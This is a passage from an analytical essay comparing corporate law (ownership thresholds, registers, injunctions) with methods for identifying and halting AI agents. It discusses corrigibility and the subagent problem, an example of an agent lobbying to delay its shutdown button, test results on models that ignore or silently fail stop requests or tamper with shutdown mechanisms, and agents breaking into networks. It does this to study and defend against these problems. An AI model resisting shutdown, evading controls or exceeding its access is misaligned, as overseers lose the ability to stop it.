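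The Commerce Department adopted a similar test for exports in September 2025. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. The old restrictions did not cover a legally separate subsidiary unless officials listed it by name. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs Commerce's export controls, explained the problem in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the affiliates rule. Listed companies could form new companies to get round the restrictions, and the bureau kept having to publish rules to add them.

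The rule can give odd results. It covers any company in which listed companies together hold at least 50%. That company then counts as an owner too, so its stakes count toward the 50% in any company it holds shares in.

Suppose that Alder is on the Entity List. The other companies below are foreign and unlisted, and unconnected investors hold the remaining shares.

| Company | Relevant owner | Alder's stake, multiplied down the chain | Covered? |
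|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | Alder, 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Cedar | Birch, 50% | 25% | Yes |
| Dogwood | Cedar, 50% | 12.5% | Yes |
| Elm | Alder, 49% | 49% | No |
| Fir | Elm, 100% | 49% | No |

Alder's economic interest in Fir is almost four times its interest in Dogwood, but the rule covers only Dogwood because the rule does not multiply percentages. Once Birch reaches the threshold, the rule treats Birch's whole stake in Cedar as a restricted owner's, and it does the same at the next step. Elm falls short of the threshold by one percentage point, so the rule does not count Elm's stake in Fir.

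If Birch bought 1% of Elm from an outside investor, restricted owners would hold 50% of Elm, and the rule would cover both Elm and Fir. Both would drop out again if Birch sold that 1% to an outsider. The test is ownership, so even if Alder controlled Elm by choosing its directors, that control alone would not automatically bring Elm under the rule, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* points out.

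Commerce dealt with some of these gaps by making exporters responsible for checking ownership. They should investigate further if a listed company has a large minority stake in a customer or shares directors with it. If they know that a listed company owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, they must resolve the doubt, get a licence or find an exemption before shipping. They are strictly liable, so an honest mistake about ownership is no defence.

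A company that thinks the rule covers it unfairly can ask afterwards to be excluded. The committee that runs the list adds entries by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to change or remove one.

The Treasury also looks beyond ownership percentages. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes how the Russian businessman Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, one for each of his young children. Before it had put any of the foundations on its list, OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in them and stopped their money from moving through American banks. The guidance includes warning signs, such as a transfer to relatives or a sale shortly before sanctions begin, but no single sign is decisive.

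This brings back much of the uncertainty that a threshold is supposed to remove. GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, had a legal opinion that an investing company was free of sanctions because no sanctioned person owned half of it. OFAC fined the firm about $216 million in June 2025 because GVA's managers knew that a sanctioned oligarch was behind the investment. GVA had managed the investment between 2018 and 2021, so although the threshold applied at once, the penalty for relying on it too literally came four years after the dealings ended. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, concludes that the threshold is now a minimum standard for checking customers.

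The affiliates rule is not in force. It applied for about six weeks before Commerce suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). On 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, Commerce extended it through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The new date matches an extension of the trade truce between the United States and China, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). Unless Commerce acts again, the rule will return unchanged. The Treasury's 50 percent rule has applied throughout.

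### What an AI operator could copy

The fast tools work in different ways, but each relies on preparation or on somebody outside the group.

| Tool | Who decides | How fast | Provisional boundary | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing order | A judge who has heard one side | Hours or days | Assets that seem to be the defendant's, including some in other names | Evidence, and banks within the court's reach |
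| Bank resolution | Regulators | Overnight or over a weekend | The failing bank and the companies it owns | Legal powers, supervision and usually a resolution plan |
| Ownership threshold | Officials list the owner; banks and exporters work out the rest | At once | Every company at or above 50% | Ownership records, and penalties for those who ignore them |

Courts and regulators can decide disputed cases later because a *gatekeeper*, a third party whose cooperation the company needs in order to act, is already holding the money or refusing the shipment. An AI system also has gatekeepers. The deletion script can't run without the cloud provider's scheduler, and neither the script nor the agents can access the old records unless the database accepts their requests.

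A freezing order protects assets without first identifying everyone who might take them, and this may be the best idea for the analyst to borrow. She could make the old database read-only. If none of the agents can undo that setting, the script will fail at two in the morning, even if she doesn't know it exists. The copiers might keep garbling names in the new database, but she could repair them from the old one. She would not have to decide whether the indexer belongs to the migration, and finance would keep that night's invoices.

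This works because she knows what she wants to protect and her firm controls it. It would be much less useful against agents that send messages, attack other companies' computers or look for new targets, since nobody can lock everything they might reach. In those cases she needs to find the agents themselves, which requires some sort of map.

An operator could make such a list by recording which agent started each new agent, and under whose permission, before the new one can do anything. The repeated step in the ownership rule transfers well to this list. If the lead agent is inside the boundary, so is every agent it started, and every agent those agents started in turn. A computer could work through the list in seconds. The result might include too many agents, much as the affiliates rule covers Dogwood on a 12.5% interest, but the operator could release the wrongly included ones afterwards.

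The percentages transfer less well to agents. A company's shares add up to 100%, so if listed owners hold half, outsiders can hold no more than the other half. Access keys have no such total, because agents can share them in full. A rule could instead measure how much of an agent's work comes from the lead agent, but a capable agent could keep that share at 49%, like Alder's in Elm. A yes-or-no test, such as whether the lead agent started the other agent or gave it the key, would be harder to game in this way.

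Commerce's treatment of doubtful ownership is also worth copying. The operator could set its databases and cloud accounts to refuse any agent without a traceable origin. Some harmless agents with poor records would lose access, but this would give their owners a reason to keep better records.

Finding time to act is harder with AI agents, because they keep working through nights and weekends. The Single Resolution Board had a night with the markets closed, and regulators usually have a weekend. Barclays had clear instructions and an obvious reason to obey them, but the money still left in about two hours, in one case through a channel that bypassed the bank's usual controls. An operator who relies on a gatekeeper should therefore test every route in advance, including scheduled jobs, and make sure the block takes effect without anyone having to read a message.

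The operator would also need to accept that it will sometimes stop too much. A freezing order is tolerable partly because the applicant has promised to pay for losses if the order proves wrongful. A firm could make a similar promise to its own departments and to customers who share its systems, which might make staff less afraid to order a shutdown. Compensation would not repair all the harm, since an agent halted halfway through a hospital's records or a payment run may leave things worse than if it had finished or never started.

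The checker remains a problem, because neither the company renting out its server nor the developer of its model has any particular duty to act when the analyst calls. Banks obey freezing orders because a court can punish them for contempt, and exporters check ownership because they are strictly liable. Before the job began, the analyst's firm would have to write an equivalent duty into its contracts, requiring a response in less than eight hours.

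## What does a company register do, and what does that job for AI processes?

A British company comes into existence only when Companies House, the national registrar, registers it. This is called *constitutive registration* because the entry creates the company instead of recording one that already exists. The company cannot own property or sign a contract before the date on its certificate of incorporation.

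In 1866, three men bought wine for a hotel company in Gravesend that they had not yet registered. They registered it a few weeks later, but it collapsed before paying, and in *Kelner v Baxter* the court made them pay the wine merchant themselves. British law still normally makes anyone who signs a contract for an unformed company personally liable for it.

The register also determines when a company ends. When the registrar strikes a company off, it ceases to exist, and whatever it still owned generally passes to the Crown.

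An AI process exists because a computer is running it, whether or not anyone has recorded who started it and why. If the analyst's firm kept a register of agents and nobody had entered the archivist, the archivist would still be moving scanned documents. Deleting an agent's entry would not stop the agent either, and would only make it harder to find.

An ordinary partnership is probably a closer match. Under English law, two people who run a business together for profit are usually partners even if they never signed or registered anything. Anyone who needs to prove the partnership exists has to look at how they behaved, and the analyst at six in the evening is in roughly the same position.

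Company registers have gaps too. Each country keeps its own (in the United States, each state does), and they list companies rather than groups. An investigator may therefore have to trace a group one shareholding at a time. A register can also be wrong about who owns or controls a company.

### Buying a company without showing a passport

A shell company has no real business but can still own property and hold a bank account. International standards set by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, require that the authorities can trace a shell company to its *beneficial owner*, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The firms that form and sell companies are supposed to check their customers' identity.

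Researchers tested whether they do in an experiment called Global Shell Games. In 2010–11 the team invented 21 consultants and sent 7,146 enquiries in their names to 3,773 firms around the world. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the customer had to provide. The team repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 enquiries. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports both rounds.

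| Firm's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Wanted certified photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Wanted photo ID, uncertified | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Wanted no ID | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 22% of the replies offered a company without asking for any identification. A customer who wanted an untraceable company would have had to approach about 25 firms in offshore financial centres, but only about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. American firms rarely answered, but more than 40% of those that did answer did not ask for ID.

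Some of the invented customers looked like corrupt officials or terrorist financiers. Sharman (2014) writes in *Global Shell Games* that most firms treated risky and harmless customers much the same, although they were warier of terrorist financing. American firms also reacted when an email falsely claimed that the tax authority enforced the ownership rules. This may mean firms take an identity rule more seriously when they know who will punish them for ignoring it.

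Governments had spent the decade tightening ownership rules, but the experiment found no improvement. The second round used a different list of firms, so the small rise in the bottom row doesn't prove that checks got worse. The researchers also asked only for offers, and some firms might have wanted a passport before completing the sale.

Public registers of beneficial owners became popular during the same decade, but they typically recorded whatever people declared. For example, Findley and colleagues found entries on the British register for a "Mr Jesus Christ", with Heaven listed as his residence, and a "Mr XXXXXX".

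This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the owner, but less so for someone who only wants to stop the company. Mr XXXXXX's company is still on the register under its own name and number, so a judge can freeze its bank account and the registrar can strike it off. An AI operator could easily have the opposite problem of knowing which department is responsible for every agent but not how many agents are running.

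### Ownership registers since 2022

In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened beneficial-ownership registers to the general public, because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. The authorities kept their access. In 2024 EU lawmakers partly reopened the registers to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists and campaigners working on money laundering, and gave member states until July 2026 to comply.

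The United States has largely stopped collecting information about who owns companies. Starting in January 2024, companies had to report their owners to the Treasury (Weber and Issar, 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*). The Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It will also delete the information Americans already reported (U.S. Treasury, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*). Foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report their foreign owners.

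In Britain, by contrast, new directors and "people with significant control", roughly the beneficial owners, have had to prove their identity since 18 November 2025, and existing directors were given a twelve-month transition period, as the government explains in *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force*. By the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had confirmed that they had done so, according to Companies House figures in *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026). The transition was due to close on 17 November 2026. Knights' *Companies House extends the deadline for compulsory ID checks* reports that checks on the people who file a company's documents have been postponed until at least November 2026.

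A public register of AI agents would probably meet similar resistance, because it would reveal what firms use their agents for, and small businesses would complain about the paperwork. To carry out a halt, the analyst needs only a list that her own firm can read, so the list can stay private.

### What an agent's identifier identifies

Several kinds of identifier for AI agents already exist, and they don't all identify the same thing. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four kinds.

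| Identity | What it picks out | In the analyst's system | Use in a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights | The model that all the agents except the checker run on | Far too broad, since other customers use the same model |
| Agent | One deployment: a model with its instructions and tools | The indexer as the firm set it up | May cover thousands of running copies |
| Workload | One running instance | One copier's process | Precise, but doesn't show what the copier is working on |
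| Delegated | Permission that someone has passed on | The analyst's permission, or finance's | Can separate the indexer's two jobs |

In a report accompanying the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the ways of identifying AI agents that companies were using by mid-2026. Google Cloud ties each agent's identity to the environment it runs in, so stolen credentials don't work elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud has a similar service. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs the requests it sends to websites, and Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, can check such signatures. A signature can show that a request came from ChatGPT's agent, but not which copy of the agent sent it.

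Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE the most mature option for single instances. SPIFFE is an open standard for giving a running program a short-lived certificate after checking where and how it is running. The certificate shows that a request comes from a trusted program, but not what the program will do next. If the firm had used SPIFFE, each copier could have had a valid certificate while it garbled the names.

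China has perhaps gone furthest towards a public registry. Bengio and colleagues report that China's internet regulator, in a 2026 guide, calls for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, capabilities and compliance certificates. National standards now in preparation would give identifiers both to agent software and to each running instance.

Most organisations are far from doing this. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% let them share access keys, as the analyst's firm does. When several agents use one key, the database can't identify which of them is making a request.

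Registration alone would not fix this. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) describes a scheme that lets any program register itself with a server and receive credentials without proving who is behind it. This makes it easy to connect new software but also creates large numbers of anonymous clients. They resemble Mr XXXXXX's company, which is properly registered but gives an investigator almost no information.

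### Permission that runs out

Records of delegation deal with part of the problem. Agents often use a person's credentials directly, so a service can't distinguish the agent from the person. South recommends credentials that name both and state that the agent is acting on the person's behalf and what it is allowed to do. With these credentials, a log could separate the indexer's two jobs.

Agents that start further agents create long chains of permission, which are harder to handle. Each time one agent passes permission to another, the permission should stay the same or get narrower, so that no sub-agent can do more than the person originally allowed. OAuth, the usual standard for letting software act for a user, handles a single step well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no widely deployed standard for checking a whole chain.

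Credentials that expire may be more useful in an emergency. Suppose the old database accepted only credentials that last an hour, and a central service renewed them automatically until told to stop. At six o'clock the analyst stops all renewals for the migration. By seven, the database rejects every agent that relied on her permission, so it also rejects the deletion script at two in the morning. As with Zhu and Wang's method, the indexer can keep processing finance's invoices.

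This gives the firm a limited form of constitutive registration. An agent without a current credential still exists, but it can't act on that database. The analyst doesn't need a complete list of agents, because the database rejects any agent that isn't on the current list.

The arrangement has weak points:

- **Delay:** an agent with a fresh credential could keep working for almost an hour. A five-minute credential would reduce the damage, but a fault in the renewal service would then stop every job within five minutes.
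- **Renewal:** South points out that long jobs outlast their first credential, so developers have to provide a way to renew it. If the cloud scheduler can obtain a new credential for the script through some other route, the script will still run.
- **Approval:** asking a person to approve each renewal sounds safer, but South warns that people who face thousands of requests start approving them by reflex.

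It also works only where someone can require the check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. The analyst's firm can require expiring credentials on its own databases. It would need an agreement to require them of the checker's provider, and it cannot control what a stranger's server accepts.

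### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal solution that would reach further, the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp. Humans would own it and AIs would run it, and it could hold property, make contracts and appear in court like any other company. A public registry would record its human owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only once registered.

The company would act through digital signatures:

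1. The owner registers the A-corp and gives its private key, a secret code used for signing, to an AI manager.
2. The manager gives other agents tokens with narrower powers. In the article's scenario about a home-internet assistant, one copy may inspect network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100.
3. An agent presents its token whenever it acts for the A-corp. A bank or seller checks the token against the registry, which should take milliseconds.
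4. The law treats anything done with a valid token as the A-corp's own act, even if an agent misused its powers. Without a valid token, the A-corp has legally done nothing.

Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp to establish two kinds of identity. One, *thin identity*, connects an AI's actions to a human who can be held responsible. The A-corp does this through its registered owners, who would normally risk only what they had invested, although courts could pierce the corporate veil as they do now.

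*Thick identity* distinguishes AIs as agents with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved. Arbel and colleagues expect scarcity, rather than officials, to group AIs by their goals. Whatever an AI is trying to achieve, it needs money and computing power, and under their scheme A-corps would own both. A manager that gave wide powers to an agent with different goals could lose the company's money to it, so managers would have reason to test other agents and limit what they may do. Some would still choose badly, and their A-corps would run out of money for computing power. The surviving A-corps would mostly be those whose powerful agents share the same goals.

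This is an ingenious way to avoid having to determine an AI's goals directly, but it is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet. Human companies can survive for years while their managers fight, especially if the owner keeps putting in money. Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to employ agents with quite different goals, giving them narrow permissions and some of the company's resources in return for their work. So even if the sorting works, an agent could belong to an A-corp without sharing its goals.

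An AI could also hide behind hundreds of A-corps. Arbel and colleagues answer that each one would cost money to register and fund, and that splitting up would make the business harder to run. The cost would have to be substantial to deter this, though. Findley and colleagues put the price of shell companies at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars each, and criminals still use them.

Arbel and colleagues also doubt that firms would adopt A-corps widely enough by choice. Someone hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They therefore argue that the law should eventually require agents to carry A-corp credentials and businesses to check them. Global Shell Games gives some reason to doubt that businesses would comply, since firms often ignored a similar duty. But checking a signature by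 computer takes almost no effort, and the computer can refuse by default, whereas asking for a passport takes effort and may lose a customer.

### Acts that nobody certified

The A-corp's certificate determines which acts the law will recognise as the company's. Sales and loans depend on that recognition, but deleting a database doesn't. A script that runs without a valid token still deletes the records, even though the A-corp has legally done nothing.

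In the home-internet scenario, the agents got onto the defence contractor's network by entering default passwords. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the agents exploring nearby routers could carry tokens that let them only look and take notes. Such a token would not have kept them out, because a router that accepts a default password doesn't require a token. The signatures could help the FBI afterwards with anything the agents had signed, such as a purchase. They would be less useful against agents that deliberately break in, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

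Arbel and colleagues define an A-corp as shut down only when the company is dissolved. It survives if one of its agents stops, and dissolution counts as shutdown even if copies of the model remain. They acknowledge that this is "not a complete solution", because individual agents may also resist being stopped. The definition is convenient for research on whether AIs resist shutdown, since anyone can look up whether a company still exists.

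It would mislead the analyst, because stopping the copiers, which is what she wanted when she noticed the garbled names, would not count as a shutdown. Dissolving the A-corp would count, even though the script would still be in the scheduler with a key that the old database accepts.

Arbel and colleagues could reply that every agent needs computing power, and that reputable sellers might refuse to supply an agent without an A-corp. Such refusals could work well against an agent that has to keep paying for servers over several months. But the deletion script needs only a few seconds of computing, and the cloud provider has already accepted the job.

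They could also point to the duty to check credentials. If the database had to check each request against the registry, revoking the A-corp's certificate at six o'clock would stop the script and everything else that used the certificate, possibly very quickly. But the firm could add the same check to its own database without creating a new kind of company. The A-corp would be most useful where several firms are involved, because the checker's provider and the analyst's firm would both recognise the same revocation.

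### Could computers keep better records than companies?

A computer can record far more than a company files. An operating system can't run a process without an entry for it, because it uses these entries to allocate processor time. In this narrow sense, AI processes have constitutive registration too. Unless an intruder has tampered with the system, its list of processes is complete at every moment, whereas companies typically file accounts once a year.

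However, each list covers only one machine. The analyst's laptop does not list the checker or the indexer, which run elsewhere. At six o'clock no machine lists the script, because it is still only an entry in the scheduler's queue and not a running process. The list also shows little about what a process is for. Unix-like systems record which process started which, but if the parent exits first, the system assigns the child a new parent and the list no longer shows the original one.

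The analyst therefore needs logs that connect events on different machines, and these often don't exist. Srinivasan writes that exchanges between agents are typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct. She proposes making firms log every handoff, including which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. These logs are meant to help courts divide the blame, but they would also have shown the analyst that the lead agent had left something with the scheduler.

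The log would help only if somebody read it before two in the morning. Someone who opened it at nine could only find out how the firm had lost its records. Anti-money-laundering rules have produced a similar problem. Findley and colleagues quote the president of the Financial Action Task Force complaining that most banks and companies fill in the forms correctly without looking for the real risks. Five busy agents can write more in an hour than the analyst could read in an evening, so she would need software to trace the lead agent's sub-agents and scheduled jobs, preferably with an alert for anything that can delete data.

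The log also has to be protected from tampering by the agents it describes. One common method adds to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If an agent changes an entry, the codes after it no longer match. The agent could recalculate them all, so someone has to keep the latest code where no agent can reach it. Bengio and colleagues describe similar protection in AGENTSAFE, an IBM framework that would tie each of an agent's actions to a cryptographic chain of evidence.

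This protects only what is already in the log. It can't reveal an action that nobody recorded, or an entry that was false from the start. A database's own log is therefore better evidence than an agent's account of what it did, because the database can record every request it receives, whoever sent it. But the database's log would contain nothing about the script until two o'clock, when the script sends its first request. She could learn about the script earlier only from the scheduler's records.

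Security restrictions can also keep logs from the people who need them. Google's guidance, which Bengio and colleagues cite, treats logs as a target for attackers because they may contain private data and details of what each tool did. A careful firm will therefore let only a few people read them. The analyst could find that only the cloud team has access to the scheduler's records, and that nobody on that team is on duty.

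## Who receives the order to stop?

When a court orders a company to stop doing something, somebody who works for the company has to read the order, decide what it requires and tell other people to stop. Company law is meant to ensure that such a person always exists, and judges can punish people who ignore the order.

### At least one human on the board

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being (Delaware Code, *Directors and Officers*, section 141(b)). Britain's *Companies Act 2006* lets one company be a director of another, but section 155 requires at least one director to be human.

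These rules give a court an *addressee*, a human it can order to stop and penalise for refusing, though that human may not know much about the business. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) explains that under American law, directors who deliberately make their company break the law breach their own duty of good faith. They must also watch for violations by others in the company, and some offenders lose the right to serve as directors.

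Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, thinks the comparison between companies and AI fails here because people can ultimately trace a company's decisions to human agents and shareholders, while even the makers of an AI system may be unable to explain what it did. This is a good objection when the aim is to assign blame, but it matters less for a halt. To stop the system, a court only needs a person who can shut it down and doesn't need to know why it acted.

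Daeenabi criticizes the human-director rule in the *Hastings Law Journal*, arguing that American companies should be free to appoint AI directors as well as human ones. If a company had only AI directors, a judge who wanted to stop the company would have to look for a human elsewhere, perhaps among its managers or owners.

### Orders that people apply to themselves

An *injunction* is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Disobeying one is *contempt of court*, for which a judge can impose fines or prison. In American federal courts, Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, determines whom an injunction binds. It covers the following people, if they actually know about it:

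- the parties to the case;
- their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys;
- anyone else "in active concert or participation" with any of these.

The order must describe the forbidden act in reasonable detail, but it need not name everyone who might commit it. Suppose a court ordered the analyst's firm to stop moving customer records. The order would bind the analyst as soon as she heard about it, along with any colleague or outside consultant who knew about it and might otherwise keep helping, even if the judge did not know they existed. Each person would check the order against their own work and stop whatever it forbade. A finance clerk could see that the order did not cover invoices and continue processing them.

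The analyst has been listing processes and trying to decide which belong to the migration. An injunction instead specifies the act and leaves people to work out who is covered. If they are unsure, they can ask the court. In *One11 Imports v. Nuop* (2016), a federal court repeated that judges may clarify an injunction's scope to prevent "unwitting contempt".

Sharing the defendant's goals is not enough to bring someone under the order. In 1966 a court ordered a breakaway Baha'i group to stop using the faith's names and symbols. That group later dissolved, and decades afterwards the main American Baha'i body tried to have newer groups with similar beliefs held in contempt. The trial judge refused because their legal connection to the original group was too weak, and the Seventh Circuit agreed in *National Spiritual Assembly v. National Spiritual Assembly* (2010). A boundary based on shared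 goals, one of the analyst's options, would probably have included the newer groups.

Whom an order binds can also depend on when it is issued. In December 1997, a publisher shipped nearly 6,000 copies of *The Joy of Trek* to distributors and shops. According to LexPlug's summary of *Paramount Pictures Corp. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc.*, a court later stopped the publisher from selling the book, but the shops already owned their copies, so the injunction did not bind them. By the same reasoning, an order against an AI developer might not bind people who had already downloaded its model.

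The deletion script is similar in that the lead agent handed it over before anyone said stop, but the cloud provider has not bought the script and is running it for the firm. A provider that knew about the order and ran the script anyway would struggle to claim that it was acting independently.

### Passing the order to sub-agents

A sub-agent that did the employee's job would have to receive the order, recognise it as genuine and work out whether the order covered its task. It would then have to stop, and make sure that anything it had started also stopped.

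Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues included that last duty in a 2015 paper on *corrigibility*, the property of an AI that does not resist when authorised people correct it or switch it off. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, lists their five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
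3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal job.

Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered failed the fourth requirement. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author, explains the difficulty in *The subagent problem is really hard*. An AI may be willing to switch itself off yet have no reason to switch off its sub-agents. Its designers could tell it to switch those off too, but they would first have to define "sub-agent". Armstrong asks whether the term would cover a company, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate.

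He finds it more promising to make the AI want to remove all traces of its existence, which would presumably include its sub-agents. This would be awkward for an operator, because the logs that the analyst needs are also traces.

Holtman says his own design meets all five requirements. It changes the agent's reward function, the score the agent tries to maximise. He illustrates the problem with a simulated car factory that can build ten cars at each step. A petrol car earns 2 points before people press a stop button and loses 2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. If the agent does nothing to influence them, people press the button after six steps.

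The agent can build one car fewer and use the spare capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed later. This raises its score, because a step spent building petrol cars before the press earns 20 points and the best step after it earns only 10. If one round of lobbying can delay the press by at least a step and a half, nobody presses the button during the factory's 25 steps.

If electric cars earn 2 points after the press, a step is worth 20 points either way, and the agent stops lobbying. At 2.5 points it lobbies for an *earlier* press, which breaks the third requirement. The designers would have trouble choosing the right number in advance, so Holtman, using an idea of Armstrong's, has the agent calculate the compensation when the button is pressed. An agent that gains nothing by avoiding the button also has less reason to build a sub-agent that would avoid it.

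The first requirement refers to a separate reward function for shutdown behaviour, and the person who writes it still has to define what it means to stop. If the function rewarded the lead agent only for ending its own process, the archivist would carry on moving documents. If it rewarded the lead agent for ending everything it had started, the designer would need a rule for what that includes, such as whether a script waiting in a queue counts.

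Holtman's mathematical model doesn't need to define what counts as a sub-agent because it treats everything in its universe, including people and falling apples, as a physical process. That is reasonable in a simulation whose agent can predict the future perfectly, but the analyst can't even see what is in the scheduler. Holtman also mentions a later paper of his in which an agent meets all the listed requirements but is still less corrigible than people would like.

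Most current agents are language models, which don't have a simple reward function that an operator can rewrite. Operators mostly rely on telling them to stop, and researchers have started measuring how often the agents obey.

### How often agents stop when told

In the 2025 Palisade Research experiments, some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a task. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in October 2026 on a wider range of tasks. They took recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop and asked a model to respond.

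Biyani and colleagues took 50 recordings from each of two sets of test problems, SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 50 from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They tried six requests at ten points in each recording on seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. The requests included a plain "stop now", a production emergency, a cancelled task and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget.

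When asked to stop, a model could comply, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature showing whether the request came from its trusted operator. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without signatures. In another test, they hid a fake stop request inside a file or query result that the model had to read, so the correct response was to keep working.

| Model | Didn't stop, signed request: SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Didn't stop, unsigned request: Terminal-Bench | Stopped for a fake request |
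|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Most models nearly always stopped when they could check the signature on a request to stop. Without a signature, Qwen and Fable were the best at resisting fake requests but also ignored many genuine ones, while Gemini usually obeyed both. Forged court orders pose a similar problem, but a bank clerk who doubts a faxed order can telephone the court.

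On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason models gave for continuing was doubt about the request, which 38.6% of the responses that failed to stop called suspicious. Few of these models had checked the signature. Others put the task first or wanted to complete nearly finished work. Kimi treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the SWE-chat tests, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine.

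In the tests without signatures, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning that the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator who watched only for refusals would have missed these failures.

The analyst might do better to say that the migration is cancelled than to order a stop. Across all the signed tests, models were most likely to comply when told that the team had cancelled the task. On SWE-chat they ignored that message 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a direct order to stop.

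External AI judges easily recognised the two sets of test problems as evaluations, so models may have behaved better than they would in ordinary use. The judges were about as likely to label the SWE-chat tests as evaluations as they were to label real work that way. None of the tests could detect an agent that had persuaded its operator not to ask for a shutdown.

Each test also involved one model and one request, and the researchers recorded the model's answer without ending any process. We can therefore infer little about what would happen if the analyst told the lead agent to stop and pass the message on. All six agents would have to comply. If each ignored the order 3.6% of the time, the average on Terminal-Bench, and their failures were independent, all six would stop about 80% of the time. At Qwen's rate of 11.7%, all six would stop 47% of the time. Copies of one model might well fail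 together, which would change these numbers.

The calculation also assumes that every agent receives the order. The lead agent might forget to tell the archivist, and it can't send the deletion script an instruction that the script can process. A sub-agent would receive the order as a message from another agent, possibly without the operator's signature, so the results for unsigned requests may be more relevant. A sub-agent that was good at rejecting fake orders might reject this genuine one too.

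### Ordering the cloud provider instead

The agents' willingness to obey matters much less if someone else can shut them down. Every agent in the analyst's example runs on a machine owned by her firm or by a company with human officers. A court could order those officers to stop the agents, and their engineers could do so whether or not the agents agreed. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the specialised chips behind advanced AI are also relatively easy to control, because they are detectable and countable and few companies supply them.

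Tools for containing AI agents are improving. Blycha and colleagues describe a platform that the chipmaker NVIDIA announced in September 2026. It confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave.

Probably the best defence of the corporate-group analogy is that an order to stop an AI system would reach people in the same way as an order to stop a company. So would a regulator's shutdown order, if a statute allowed one. The provider could also suspend the firm's whole account instead of deciding which agents belong together. That would stop the indexer and the script, but finance would lose its invoices for the night.

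The provider needs a clear legal duty to act. Nike won a judgment against a network of counterfeiters, and a company that later took over the claim sought contempt penalties against Chinese banks that had dealt with the counterfeiters. The Second Circuit ruled against the company in *Next Investments, LLC v. Bank of China* (2021). It was doubtful that the banks had been in "active concert" with the counterfeiters or that the court orders against the counterfeiters reached the banks' foreign branches, and nobody had tried to enforce the orders against the banks before asking for penalties.

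Some claimants therefore want the order to mention service providers expressly. Publishers in *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1* proposed wording that would bind any provider that knew of the injunction and controlled accounts connected with the defendants' sales.

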